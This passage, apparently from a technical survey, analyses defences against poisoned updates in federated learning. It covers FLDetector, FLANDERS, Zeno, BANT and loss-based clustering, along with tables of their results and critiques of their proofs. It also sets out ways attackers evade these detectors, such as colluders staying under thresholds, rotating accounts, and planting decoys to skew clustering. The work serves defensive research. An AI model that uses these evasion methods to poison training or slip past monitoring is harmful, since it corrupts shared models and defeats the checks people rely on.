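2. For each window, it picks a reference worker whose total lies within a threshold D of the totals of more than half the workers.
3. It removes any worker whose total is more than 2D from the reference in either window.
4. It averages the remaining gradients and updates the model.

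In the 20-worker example, two honest totals are typically 42 apart after 100 rounds, so D = 50 would suit a 100-round window. The colluders would cross the limit of 100 after about 62 rounds, and by then they would have pushed the summed averages about 19 sideways. Honest noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a window 100 times as long needs a threshold only ten times as large. The largest constant push that stays under that threshold is then a tenth as large per round.

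Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the method never removes an honest worker, and that attackers who stay under the thresholds can do little harm to convergence. The proof holds for any share of Byzantine workers below half and does not require a convex loss. It assumes that every honest gradient is an unbiased estimate of the same true gradient and that the noise never exceeds a fixed bound.

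The experiments used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Krum's guarantee doesn't cover four attackers among ten workers, so the table shows its results with three. Training with only the honest workers gave 91.7% accuracy.

| Attack | Safeguard | Krum | Geometric median | Attackers the safeguard caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 91.8% | 22.4% | 22.0% | All |
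| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 70.9% | 59.7% | All |
| Swapped labels | 92.4% | 83.5% | 83.1% | None |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4% | 79.3% | 74.4% | None |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3% | 28.7% | 23.1% | None |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.7 | 92.1% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 0 to 4 |

The detection rate is a poor guide to protection here. The safeguard detected none of the participants who swapped labels, but their updates did not reduce final accuracy. The most damaging attack, scaled to stay just under the thresholds, reduced accuracy by 2.4 points. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the same attack left the model with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 68.0% under the A Little Is Enough attack.

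Allen-Zhu and colleagues set the thresholds by first running the task on a worker they knew to be honest. An operator without such a worker would have to guess how far honest workers' totals normally spread.

### FLDetector: predicting the next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, compare each participant with its own past instead of with the group. The server predicts participant i's next gradient from its last one:

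ĝᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + Ĥ(t) · (w(t) − w(t−1))

Ĥ is an estimate of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Calculating the Hessian for each participant would require too much computation, so the server makes one estimate for all participants from the last ten changes in the model and in the aggregated update. The server measures the distance between each participant's predicted and received updates, divides it by the sum of these distances over all participants, and averages the result over ten rounds to get the participant's score. If the scores form more than one cluster, the server splits the participants into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training.

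Suppose the model has a single parameter w and the loss is w²/2, so the gradient equals w and the Hessian is 1. The server has just moved w from 10 to 9.

| Participant | Sent at w = 10 | Prediction for w = 9 | Sent at w = 9 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Honest at first, then reverses its gradient | 10 | 9 | −9 | 18 |
| Reverses its gradient both times | −10 | −11 | −9 | 2 |
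| Adds 5 to its gradient both times | 15 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Honest, but its data change | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Comparing a participant's update with its past updates reveals a sudden change of behaviour, but it misses a constant push in one direction, which is the kind of attack that accumulates most efficiently. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) exploits this weakness by keeping each malicious participant's updates consistent from round to round.

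Zhang and colleagues present a proof that attackers who reverse their gradients in every round have higher expected scores than honest participants, given IID data, exact local gradients and a small learning rate. But the proof uses an honest value for the attacker's previous update, so it describes an attacker who was honest in the previous round (second row, error 18) rather than one who reverses every round (third row, error 2).

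The experiments were more encouraging. About 28% of participants were malicious, the data were moderately uneven, and everyone took part in every round. On FEMNIST, FLDetector missed no attackers under any of four attacks and four aggregation rules, and wrongly flagged between 0% and 20% of honest participants. Without the Hessian term, when the server predicted a repeat of the last update, its classification accuracy under an untargeted attack with median aggregation fell from 100% to 67%.

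On CIFAR-10, that attack cut the accuracy of a model trained with the median from 65.8% to 27.8%, and FLDetector restored accuracy to 65.9%. FLDetector did worse against a backdoor version of A Little Is Enough. With plain averaging, it missed 36% of attackers and flagged 14% of honest participants.

### FLANDERS: updates as a time series

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, treat the participants' models as a time series. Their filter, FLANDERS, arranges the models from round t in a matrix Θ(t), with one row per parameter and one column per participant. It then fits the forecast

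Θ(t) ≈ A · Θ(t−1) · B

where A describes how parameters influence one another and B does the same for participants. A participant's score is the squared distance between its actual column and the forecast. The server keeps the k participants with the lowest scores. Before refitting, it replaces the columns it has rejected with earlier models from the same participants or with the global model, so that an attacker's past updates don't become the new normal.

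Gabrielli and colleagues fitted the forecast on 500 randomly chosen parameters to limit computation. With 100 participants, A and B contain 260,000 coefficients, but the default history of two rounds supplies at most 100,000 values to fit. Many sets of coefficients could therefore match that history equally well.

The evidence that honest participants are more predictable comes from an experiment with one honest and one malicious participant on MNIST. Consecutive honest models shared more information than consecutive malicious ones under all four attacks, though the gap was least certain for the A Little Is Enough attack. The detection test used 100 participants with uneven data over 50 rounds, with new attackers chosen each round. The table gives recall, the share of malicious updates that FLANDERS caught, when 20% of participants were malicious.

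| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A Little Is Enough | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Min-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimised against the aggregation rule | 13% | 13% | 58% | 100% |

Two results in the last row are worse than the 20% expected from flagging participants at random. With 80% malicious participants, FLANDERS detected every malicious participant in every test. On MNIST, adding FLANDERS to plain averaging raised accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack from 11% to 84%.

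These figures probably overstate how well the filter would work in practice. Precision, the share of flagged participants who are malicious, equals recall in every test. This happens when the filter flags exactly as many participants as there are attackers, so Gabrielli and colleagues appear to have set k using the true number of attackers, although they say that FLANDERS doesn't need it. The random-noise attack is also very crude. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every parameter, so a simple test of update length should catch it.

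### Retests of FLDetector

Gabrielli and colleagues ran FLDetector in the same experiments and found it no better than chance. Its precision and recall were about 20% when 20% of participants were malicious, and about 80% when 80% were.

The comparison disadvantaged FLDetector in several ways. Changing the attackers every round undermines its ten-round average, as Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge. The runs ended after 50 rounds, which is when Zhang and colleagues start detection by default. Precision again equalled recall, which suggests that the test flagged a fixed number of participants instead of using FLDetector's clustering step.

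*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers accurately, and attributed this to non-IID data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often flag honest participants, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together.

### Honest participants who look suspicious

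Persistent differences in data accumulate just as an attack does. The next table uses the earlier example with noise of length 3. The average gradient of the participant with rare data differs from the true gradient by a vector of length 2, perpendicular to the true gradient. The figures assume 100 rounds, a true gradient that barely changes and an accurate Hessian.

| Participant | Distance of its total from the true total | FLDetector's typical error | Cosine of its total with the true gradient |
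|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest | 30 | 4.2 | 0.96 |
| Honest with rare data | 202 | 4.2 | 0.44 |
| Colluder with a constant shift | 158 | near 0 | 0.32 |
| Attacker who reverses its gradient | 202 | 4.2 | −0.96 |

The safeguard would remove the participant with rare data sooner than the colluder. FLDetector would accept that participant, but it would also accept the reversed gradients and give the colluder a lower suspicion score than any honest participant. The direction of the totals clearly separates the reversed gradients from the rare data. It separates the rare data from the colluder much less clearly, and the colluder could raise its cosine by shifting a little less.

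Comparing updates with past ones can also wrongly flag an honest participant whose data changes. A hospital that buys a new scanner may send a very different gradient from one round to the next. In the one-parameter example, such a change produced an error of 4, twice the error for the attacker who reversed its gradient all along. The image experiments on all three detectors used fixed datasets, so they don't show how often this would lead to false alarms.

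Participants who seldom take part have too little history to judge. If a server picks 1% of participants at random each round, each participant is picked about ten times in 1,000 rounds, and only one in a hundred of those picked also took part in the previous round. FLANDERS gives participants who missed the previous round a fallback score, the distance between their model and the current global model. This measures only the length of the update, not its direction, so a short backward update would pass. SENTINEL, a method for monitoring language-model training, also needs time to build up history because it relies on running averages.

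### Attackers who wait or take turns

Behaving honestly at first does not help an attacker much against these detectors. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had an attacker act honestly for half a pass through the data before it started the A Little Is Enough attack. Its distance from the reference then grew linearly, and the safeguard soon caught it. Zhang and colleagues had attackers alternate between 50 honest rounds and 50 hostile ones, and FLDetector identified them about ten rounds into the first attack.

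An attack is more effective when the attacker switches between workers. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different workers can be Byzantine in each round, their lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those with memory. Worker momentum can also spread the damage. If an attacker controls each of three workers in turn and adds a vector v to the gradient of whichever one it controls, all three momenta end up with an average bias of about v/3, and so does their median. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulated switching attacks on three workers over 3,000 rounds. Training drifted towards worse solutions with both the average and the median, and stronger attacks increased the drift.

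The safeguard can tolerate slow switching if the server regularly readmits everyone. It still performed well against the A Little Is Enough attack when reset every six passes through the data, and the theory allows workers to exchange identities at each reset. Faster switching, or a steady supply of new accounts, defeats the safeguard. In the 20-worker example, the attacker could abandon its four accounts every 60 rounds, just before the safeguard would remove them, and register four more. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend registering all participants in advance, perhaps with proof of identity, but a system open to anonymous volunteers can't easily do this.

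## The change in loss that an update causes

In a loss test, the server applies the update to a copy of the model and measures whether the loss on its evaluation data falls. Unlike detectors that rely on past updates, this test can be used on a new account as easily as on an old one.

For small steps, measuring the change in loss that an update causes is nearly the same test as comparing vectors, though it seems more direct because the purpose of training is to lower the loss.

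### The loss score

Let f be the average loss on the evaluation data, w the current parameters, u an update in the form of a gradient, and γ the step size. The loss score is

s(u) = f(w) − f(w − γu)

and is positive if the update lowers the loss. Gauntlet, a system for training language models with anonymous participants, uses the same quantity under the name LossScore.

If the step is small, the loss after it is approximately

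f(w − γu) ≈ f(w) − γ (g · u) + (γ²/2) uᵀHu

where g is the gradient of f at w and H is its Hessian. Subtracting this from f(w) gives

s(u) ≈ γ (g · u) − (γ²/2) uᵀHu

The first term measures the update's direction, weighted by length, since g · u equals the cosine similarity of g and u multiplied by their lengths. The second term accounts for the curvature of the loss and grows with the square of the update's length, so even an update in a perfect direction can raise the loss if it is long enough.

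For example, take a model with one parameter x = 1, a loss of x²/2 and a step size of 0.1. The gradient and the curvature are both 1.

| Update | Cosine with the gradient | New x | First term | Curvature term | Loss score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| −1 | −1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.005 | −0.105 |
| 25 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 3.125 | −0.625 |

If a parameter is 10 away from the minimum at zero, the best update moves it by 10, and any update above 20 raises the loss. An update of 25 overshoots the minimum and leaves the parameter 15 away on the other side. A cosine test would give updates of 1, 10 and 25 the same score because they all point in the same direction. Grad-BANT detects the overshoot without measuring the loss, by replacing the curvature term with an upper limit.

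The formula also implies that a server that scores updates by their loss on four images is, to first order, comparing them with a gradient computed from those images. If the images are unrepresentative, or too few to average out the noise, the loss score has the same faults as a bad reference gradient.

### Honest noise and the size of the step

The curvature term penalises noise. Suppose again that the true gradient has length 1 and honest noise has length 3, and that the loss curves equally in every direction. Let c be the step size times the curvature. The table gives expected loss scores, divided by the step size, on accurate evaluation data.

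| Update | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest update | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Average of 100 honest updates | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| A Little Is Enough, z = 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| A Little Is Enough, z = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Inner product manipulation, ε = 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Inner product manipulation, ε = 10 | −10.5 | −15 | −25 |

As with Grad-BANT's length penalty, a single honest update lowers the loss only up to c = 0.2, but the average of 100 such updates lowers it until c reaches about 1.8. Operators choose the step size for the averaged update, so a step that suits training may be too long for judging participants individually. At c = 0.3, a short backward vector scores higher than a typical honest update.

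The server can use a smaller step for the test than for training. This stops the curvature term from penalising noise in honest updates, but it also makes the score depend almost entirely on the update's direction. At every step size in the table, A Little Is Enough scores at least as well as an honest update, as it does on cosine similarity.

### Zeno: ranking workers by loss

The inventors of inner product manipulation also designed one of the first defences based on the loss score. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, give each update u the score

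f(w) − f(w − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where the last term is a penalty on length, with a small weight ρ. They reason that a short update does less harm even if it is false, and that honest updates can more easily cancel it out. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It waits until all m workers have sent their gradients.
2. It draws a fresh random sample of evaluation data.
3. It scores every gradient on that sample and ranks them.
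4. It discards the b lowest-ranked gradients and averages the rest.

The server draws the sample only after the gradients arrive, so attackers can't tailor their vectors to those examples. They may still know what the data look like in general.

Zeno uses a ranking instead of a fixed threshold, so honest workers who score badly by chance don't all lose their influence at once. The ranking is also the basis for the claim that one honest worker is enough. If 12 of 20 workers are malicious and b is 12, Zeno keeps the eight highest-scoring gradients. Eight workers are honest, so a malicious gradient is kept only if it scores at least as well as an honest one it displaces.

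The operator must set b to at least the number of attackers, and so needs an upper limit on how many attackers there could be. To protect against 19 attackers among 20 workers, the operator has to set b to 19 and apply a single gradient per round, which gives up the benefit of averaging.

The published theorem also leaves an error that further training does not remove. With 20 workers, 12 of them malicious, and b = 12, the bound on the average squared gradient length levels off at V/4, where V is the variance of an honest gradient. At that level, the noise in one honest gradient is twice as long as the true gradient. With 19 malicious workers and b = 19, the bound levels off at 2V.

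Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers and a small convolutional network, averaging the results over ten runs. Each worker computed its gradient on 100 images, and the server scored each gradient on four. Without faults, the network learned as fast with Zeno as with plain averaging.

In one test, the faulty workers trained on images whose label k had been changed to 9 − k. With eight faulty workers, Zeno did about as well as Krum, and with 12 it did much better than Krum, the median and plain averaging. In another test, the faulty workers all sent the same reversed gradient. With 12 of them, only Zeno kept training from failing completely, though the model learned more slowly than without faults. Plain averaging did surprisingly well with eight, because the honest gradients outnumbered the reversed ones and cancelled them out.

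Training with Zeno also made reasonable progress when each worker held different data, but in that test the server could draw its evaluation images from the whole dataset, which a server in federated learning cannot do. The experiments did not include attacks designed to evade Zeno.

Four evaluation images are too few to score a single update reliably. For a classifier with a gradient noise scale of 20,000 images and noise spread evenly over its million parameters, chance alone would make about one honest update in six appear to raise the loss and about one reversed update in six appear to lower it. Training can survive these errors because the server draws new images each round and the errors partly cancel, but a single low score is weak evidence that a worker is malicious.

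### The error in Zeno's proof

According to Xie and colleagues, the rate of convergence doesn't depend on how noisy the evaluation is, so in theory one evaluation example would be enough. In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) found a mistake in the proof of this claim.

The proof uses the fact that a model's average loss over random samples equals its true loss, which holds for any model chosen independently of the sample. But Zeno uses the sample to decide which gradients to apply, so the next model depends on the sample and its measured loss tends to be too low. Similarly, if a teacher gives many students a one-question test and picks the top scorer, the score probably overstates what that student knows.

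A simple case with three workers shows how attackers could exploit this. Half of all examples are type A and half are type B, and the server scores each update on one random example. For simplicity, this case leaves out the length penalty.

| Worker | Fall in loss on type A | Fall in loss on type B | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First attacker | 3 | −5 | −1 |
| Second attacker | −5 | 3 | −1 |

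With b = 2, Zeno applies only the update with the highest score. That is the first attacker's update, with a score of 3, if the server draws type A, and the second attacker's if it draws type B. The true loss rises by 1 either way, although every measurement is unbiased and the attackers never know which example the server will draw. A sample of several hundred examples would contain both types in roughly equal numbers, and the honest update would score highest.

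Because of the mistake, the theorem can't justify using only one evaluation image. But Xie and colleagues found that Zeno still worked with one image when eight workers had flipped labels, so the method doesn't necessarily fail in ordinary cases.

### BANT: weights that carry over

Molodtsov and colleagues propose their own method, BANT, which keeps one fixed set of trial data on the server. It gives each worker a share in proportion to the fall in trial loss that its gradient causes, with negative scores counted as zero. The worker's weight is a running average of these shares:

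weight(t) = (1 − β) · weight(t−1) + β · share(t)

If no gradient lowers the trial loss, every worker gets an equal share. The server then multiplies each gradient by its weight and adds them up, leaving out any gradient that raised the trial loss in the current round.

Suppose three workers start with equal weights, β is 0.5, and their gradients change the trial loss as follows.

| Worker | Fall in trial loss | Share | New weight | Used this round |
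|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.54 | Yes |
| B | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | Yes |
| C | −0.2 | 0 | 0.17 | No |

If all three do equally well in the next round, C returns with a weight of 0.25. The momentum on weights therefore keeps an honest worker from losing all its influence after one bad gradient. It also lets an attacker keep weight earned by behaving well, so BANT also needs the rule that excludes harmful gradients immediately. As the algorithm is written, the model doesn't change in a round where every gradient raises the trial loss.

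The guarantee for BANT requires only one honest worker per round, and the attackers may change from round to round. It assumes a convex trial loss. The bound on the average squared gradient has four parts:

- a term that shrinks as training goes on, but is proportional to the total number of workers divided by the number of honest ones
- a term for sampling noise, which a smaller step size reduces
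- a term for differences between honest workers' data
- a term for the gap between the trial loss and the true loss, which shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of trial examples

More rounds of training do not remove the last two. The theorem also limits how much honest workers' average gradients may differ. If the permanent error for data differences is zero, these averages must lie within about 17 degrees of the true gradient.

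A variant called AutoBANT scores weighted averages of updates instead of individual updates. It searches for the weights that give the lowest trial loss when the server applies the average, and its guarantee holds even when the loss isn't convex. To first order, the score of an average is the average of the individual scores, so the advantage comes from the curvature term, which shrinks when the noise in different updates cancels.

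### How BANT compares with Zeno

Molodtsov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, identically distributed data and 500 trial images. The table gives accuracy, with the share of malicious workers in brackets.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Zeno | BANT | AutoBANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 91.0% | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| Flipped labels (50%) | 20.7% | 15.6% | 86.1% | 88.4% |
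| Reversed gradients (40%) | 62.4% | 83.8% | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| Reversed gradients (60%) | 10.0% | 41.0% | 84.6% | 78.3% |
| Inner product manipulation (70%) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 72.5% | 66.6% |
| A Little Is Enough (40%) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% |

The comparison is unfair to Zeno because the researchers set b to 3 while between four and seven workers were malicious, and Zeno was not designed to work under those conditions. BANT has the advantage of not needing b, but the table doesn't show how the two methods compare when b is set correctly for Zeno.

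In an experiment on heart recordings, five hospitals trained a detector for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The server used 100 recordings from a separate public dataset as trial data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Attack | Zeno, b = 2 | Zeno, b = 3 | BANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Flipped labels (3 of 5) | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
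| Random gradients (3 of 5) | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Inner product manipulation (4 of 5) | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| A Little Is Enough (2 of 5) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

With b = 3, Zeno comes close to BANT and beats it once. The most worrying result is in the last row, where Zeno fails even though b = 2 matches the true number of attackers. This fits the calculation above, in which forged vectors score at least as well as honest ones, so Zeno may discard honest gradients instead.

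In the same experiment, 100 evaluation recordings from outside the five hospitals were enough to guide training. On CIFAR-10, BANT also remained stable when the researchers reduced the trial set from 500 images to 100. AutoBANT failed to converge with 100 images and was erratic with up to 200, probably because its search fits the weights to the noise in a small sample.

When the data was split unevenly using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5, BANT's accuracy swung widely from round to round, while AutoBANT's rose smoothly to between 85% and 88%. One would expect this if many honest updates do harm by themselves but help when combined.

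### The model with and without a participant

A server can also test how each participant's model affects the global model. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) proposed two such defences alongside its attacks on Krum and the trimmed mean. For each participant, the server runs its aggregation rule with and without that participant's model and compares the results on a small validation set. Loss-based rejection removes the c participants whose inclusion raises the loss most, where c is the assumed maximum number of attackers. Error-based rejection does the same with the share of wrong predictions.

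This test is relative. With plain averaging over n participants, including participant i changes the averaged update by

(uᵢ − average of the others) / n

so an update that lowers the loss still counts against its sender if the others lower it more. The change is also small when n is large. With 100 participants, one of them moves the average by only a hundredth of the difference.

Fang and colleagues tested both defences on handwritten digits, using a linear classifier, 100 validation images and 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The table gives error rates.

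| Rule | No attack | Attack designed for Krum | Attack designed for the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 13% |
| Krum, error-based rejection | 14% | 62% | 13% |
| Krum, loss-based rejection | 14% | 58% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 15% | 23% |
| Trimmed mean, error-based rejection | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| Trimmed mean, loss-based rejection | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 17% | 19% |
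| Median, error-based rejection | 13% | 21% | 25% |
| Median, loss-based rejection | 13% | 20% | 13% |

Loss-based rejection completely removed the effect of the attack designed for the trimmed mean. Error-based rejection did much worse, probably because the error rate on 100 images can change only in steps of one percentage point. Leaving out one participant in 100 will often change no predictions, but even a slight shift in the model's confidence changes the loss.

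Neither defence protected Krum, because colluders send nearly identical models. If the server leaves out the colluder that Krum selected, Krum can select another with almost the same model, so comparing the results with and without either one shows almost no harm. Testing each update by itself avoids this problem, because every copy would get the same bad score.

In several cases, the defence increased the error. Under the attack designed for Krum, for instance, loss-based rejection raised the median rule's error from 17% to 20%. Fang and colleagues attribute such increases to the removal of honest participants.

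### Splitting participants by loss

Both Zeno and loss-based rejection need a limit on the number of attackers. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by clustering the participants' losses. The server measures the loss of each participant's model on trusted data and splits the losses into two groups with 2-means, which puts each value with the nearer of two centres. The centres start at the lowest and highest losses. The server then averages the models in the low-loss group.

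This method ranks participants by the loss after an update instead of the fall in loss, but the order is the same. All participants start from the same model w, so each fall is the same starting loss f(w) minus the loss after the update. If the starting loss is 2.0 and three updates bring it to 1.7, 1.9 and 2.2, the falls are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The order can change if the score also penalizes the length of the update, as in Zeno, or if slow participants started from an older model.

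Kritharakis and colleagues argue that selecting models by their loss on trusted data limits the damage from malicious updates. If this loss never differs from the true loss by more than δ, and the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted data, that model's loss there is no higher than the honest models' average. Its true loss is therefore at most 2δ above their average true loss. The argument holds as long as at least one participant is honest, but it doesn't directly cover the average of several models that the method uses in practice.

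The experiments had ten participants with identically distributed data. Five of them began to attack in round 15 of 50. The table gives average accuracy from then on.

| Dataset and attack | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | Loss clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 67.3% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | 31.8% | 65.1% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10, reversed updates | 1.9% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
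| MNIST, none | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, flipped labels | 36.7% | 49.8% | 98.4% |
| MNIST, reversed updates | 9.8% | 98.3% | 98.4% |

Multi-Krum did as well as the loss-based method in most cases, although it needed to know the number of attackers. The loss-based method was clearly better when five participants flipped labels on MNIST. Their models had a high loss, but they were at least as similar to one another as the honest models were, so a rule based on distance gave the wrong result.

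The conditions favoured the defence. On CIFAR-10, the server had about 5,000 trusted images, as many as each participant, and the attackers worked independently. Colluding attackers could exploit the clustering step with a decoy. For example, if five honest models have losses near 0.5, four harmful ones have losses of 0.9, and a fifth attacker sends a decoy with a loss of 50, 2-means will put the decoy in one group and the remaining nine models in the other.

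The algorithm splits the participants even when nobody is attacking, unless all their losses are equal, so some honest participants end up in the high-loss group. This had little effect on accuracy here because everyone's data were alike and the remaining models contained much the same information. Kritharakis and colleagues leave uneven data to future work. *FedGreed* (2025), a related method intended for uneven data, picks participants one after another according to their loss on the server's data.

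### Honest participants who raise the loss

Molodtsov and colleagues note that honest gradients can raise the loss but don't report how often. Fung and colleagues measured an extreme case by adapting Reject on Negative Influence, an older method for filtering training data, to score each participant's update by its effect on validation accuracy. They reused their main digit experiment, in which each honest participant holds images of only one digit, with five sybils labelling 1s as 7s. The server had 10,000 validation images spread evenly over all ten digits.

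Nine of the ten honest participants and all five sybils received a negative score in every one of the 3,000 rounds. A server that rejected updates with negative scores would have excluded all 14, only five of them malicious. A participant who holds only 3s sends an update that makes the model predict 3 more often, which causes errors on the other nine digits. The large validation set didn't help, because it reduces only sampling noise. The one honest participant with a positive score held the 1s, probably because its updates repaired the damage the sybils were doing.

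Some attacks can produce a lower loss than honest training on rare data. Suppose an honest participant holds two of ten classes, and its model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1% on images from the other eight. If the test images are spread evenly over the classes, those eight contribute 0.8 × 6.9 = 5.5 to the model's average loss. An attack that makes the model give every class a probability of 10% produces a loss of 2.3.

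In *Sageflow*, Park, Han and colleagues (2021) observed this problem when each honest participant held two classes and attackers sent the global model's parameters multiplied by −0.1. On Fashion-MNIST, the loss didn't separate attackers from honest participants. But the attackers' models guessed almost at random, while the honest models made confident predictions even when wrong.

Sageflow therefore first measures the entropy of each model's predictions on public data, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes, and discards models above a threshold. It then weights the remaining models by

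number of training examples / (loss on public data)^δ

where a larger exponent δ penalises a high loss more strongly. The second step is for attacks such as flipped labels, which produce models that are confident but wrong. Khan and colleagues classify Sageflow as reweighting, but its entropy step is a filter.

Park and colleagues trained with 100 participants. A fifth of them took part in each round, and 20% of those were malicious. They compared Sageflow with a version of Zeno+, a successor to Zeno that rejects updates whose effect on the loss is worse than a fixed threshold. They also compared it with the geometric median, which uses no public data.

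| Dataset and attack | Plain averaging | Zeno+ | Geometric median | Sageflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, model times −0.1 | 33.7% | 31.1% | 68.0% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, model times −0.1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 16.4% | 65.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, flipped labels | 81.5% | 84.0% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | 58.0% | 57.9% | 65.0% | 64.5% |

Zeno+ did no better than plain averaging in three of the four cases. Early in training, its threshold couldn't separate the scaled models from honest ones, and flipped labels changed the loss too little to trigger a rejection. Sageflow's large gains in the first two rows come mainly from the entropy filter, so they are not evidence that loss alone works on uneven data.

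The loss can fail in the opposite way too, since a backdoored update may lower the loss on clean data.

### The cost of testing everyone

To compare updates with a trusted gradient, the server computes one gradient and then one inner product per participant. To measure the loss, it runs the evaluation data through a separate model for each participant. The table shows how many times the server runs an example through a model in one round of the experiments above.

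| Method | Models to evaluate | Examples per model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno | 21 | 4 | 84 |
| BANT | 11 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Loss-based rejection | 101 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Sageflow, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Loss clustering, CIFAR-10 | 10 | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |

In Zeno, the server does less work than a single worker, which computes a gradient on 100 images. In addition to computing losses, loss-based rejection has to run the aggregation rule 101 times, which takes a lot of computation for a rule such as Krum that compares every pair of participants.

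In Molodtsov and colleagues' simulation of ten workers on one machine, a round of CIFAR-10 training took 18 seconds with plain averaging, 29 with BANT and 49 with AutoBANT. FLTrust, which tests direction, took 58 seconds, so a loss test isn't always slower in practice than a direction test. However, loss tests need more computation as the number of participants grows, and both the model and the evaluation set may be much larger than in these experiments.

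*Zeno++* (2019) reduces the computation needed for asynchronous training, in which the server handles each gradient as it arrives. It replaces the measured fall in loss with the first-order term, the inner product of the update and a gradient computed on validation data. The server can reuse that validation gradient for several updates. Zeno++ also rescales each incoming gradient, so an update's original length no longer affects the result and the test essentially compares directions.

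## The current loss as a sign of how far training has come

A direction test needs a standard for honest updates, and the right standard changes as the model improves. The server can keep the standard up to date by tracking the current loss. Unlike a loss score, which rates a single update, the current loss is one number for the whole round, and the server can use it to adjust the threshold of another test.

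### Why a fixed threshold changes its meaning

Take the loss L = ‖w‖²/2, a round bowl whose lowest value is zero. The gradient equals w, so its length is √(2L), and it shrinks from 1 to 0.3 as the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.045. The noise in an honest update comes from sampling and need not shrink along with it. If the noise keeps a length of 3, the variance-to-norm ratio rises from 3 to 10, and an honest update's expected cosine with the true gradient falls from 0.32 to 0.10. For noise of length σ,

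expected cosine = √(2L / (2L + σ²))

The last column of the table assumes that the noise spreads evenly over 100 directions, including the gradient's.

| Loss | Gradient length | Cosine with the true gradient | Cosine between two honest updates | Honest updates with a negative cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.04% |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 0.045 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 16% |
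| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 37% |

Suppose a server with an accurate reference gradient accepts updates whose cosine is at least 0.2. Most honest updates pass at a loss of 0.5, but few do at 0.045. A threshold of 0.05 from the start would accept more honest updates later, but it would be too lenient with attackers early on. A forged vector as long as an honest update would need a component of only 0.16 along the gradient and could be almost perpendicular to it. A threshold of half the expected cosine would start at 0.16 and end at 0.05. FLTrust's cut-off at zero needs no adjustment, but the last column shows that it also makes more mistakes as the loss falls.

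The formula works only if the server knows the lowest loss the model can reach. A language model can't predict every next word, so its loss levels off well above zero. If that minimum were 2, the same stretch of training would reduce the loss by only 18%, from 2.5 to 2.045, but would still shrink the gradient by 70%.

### Equal losses, different gradients

Most loss surfaces are steeper in some directions than in others. Consider a model with two parameters and the loss

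L = (100a² + b²) / 2

With the loss (100a² + b²)/2, the points (a, b) = (0.1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of 0.5. The gradient is (100a, b), so its length is 10 at the first point and 1 at the second. With noise of length 3, honest updates have an expected cosine of 0.96 with the true gradient at the first point and 0.32 at the second. A cosine threshold based on the loss alone would be the same at both points, so it can't suit both.

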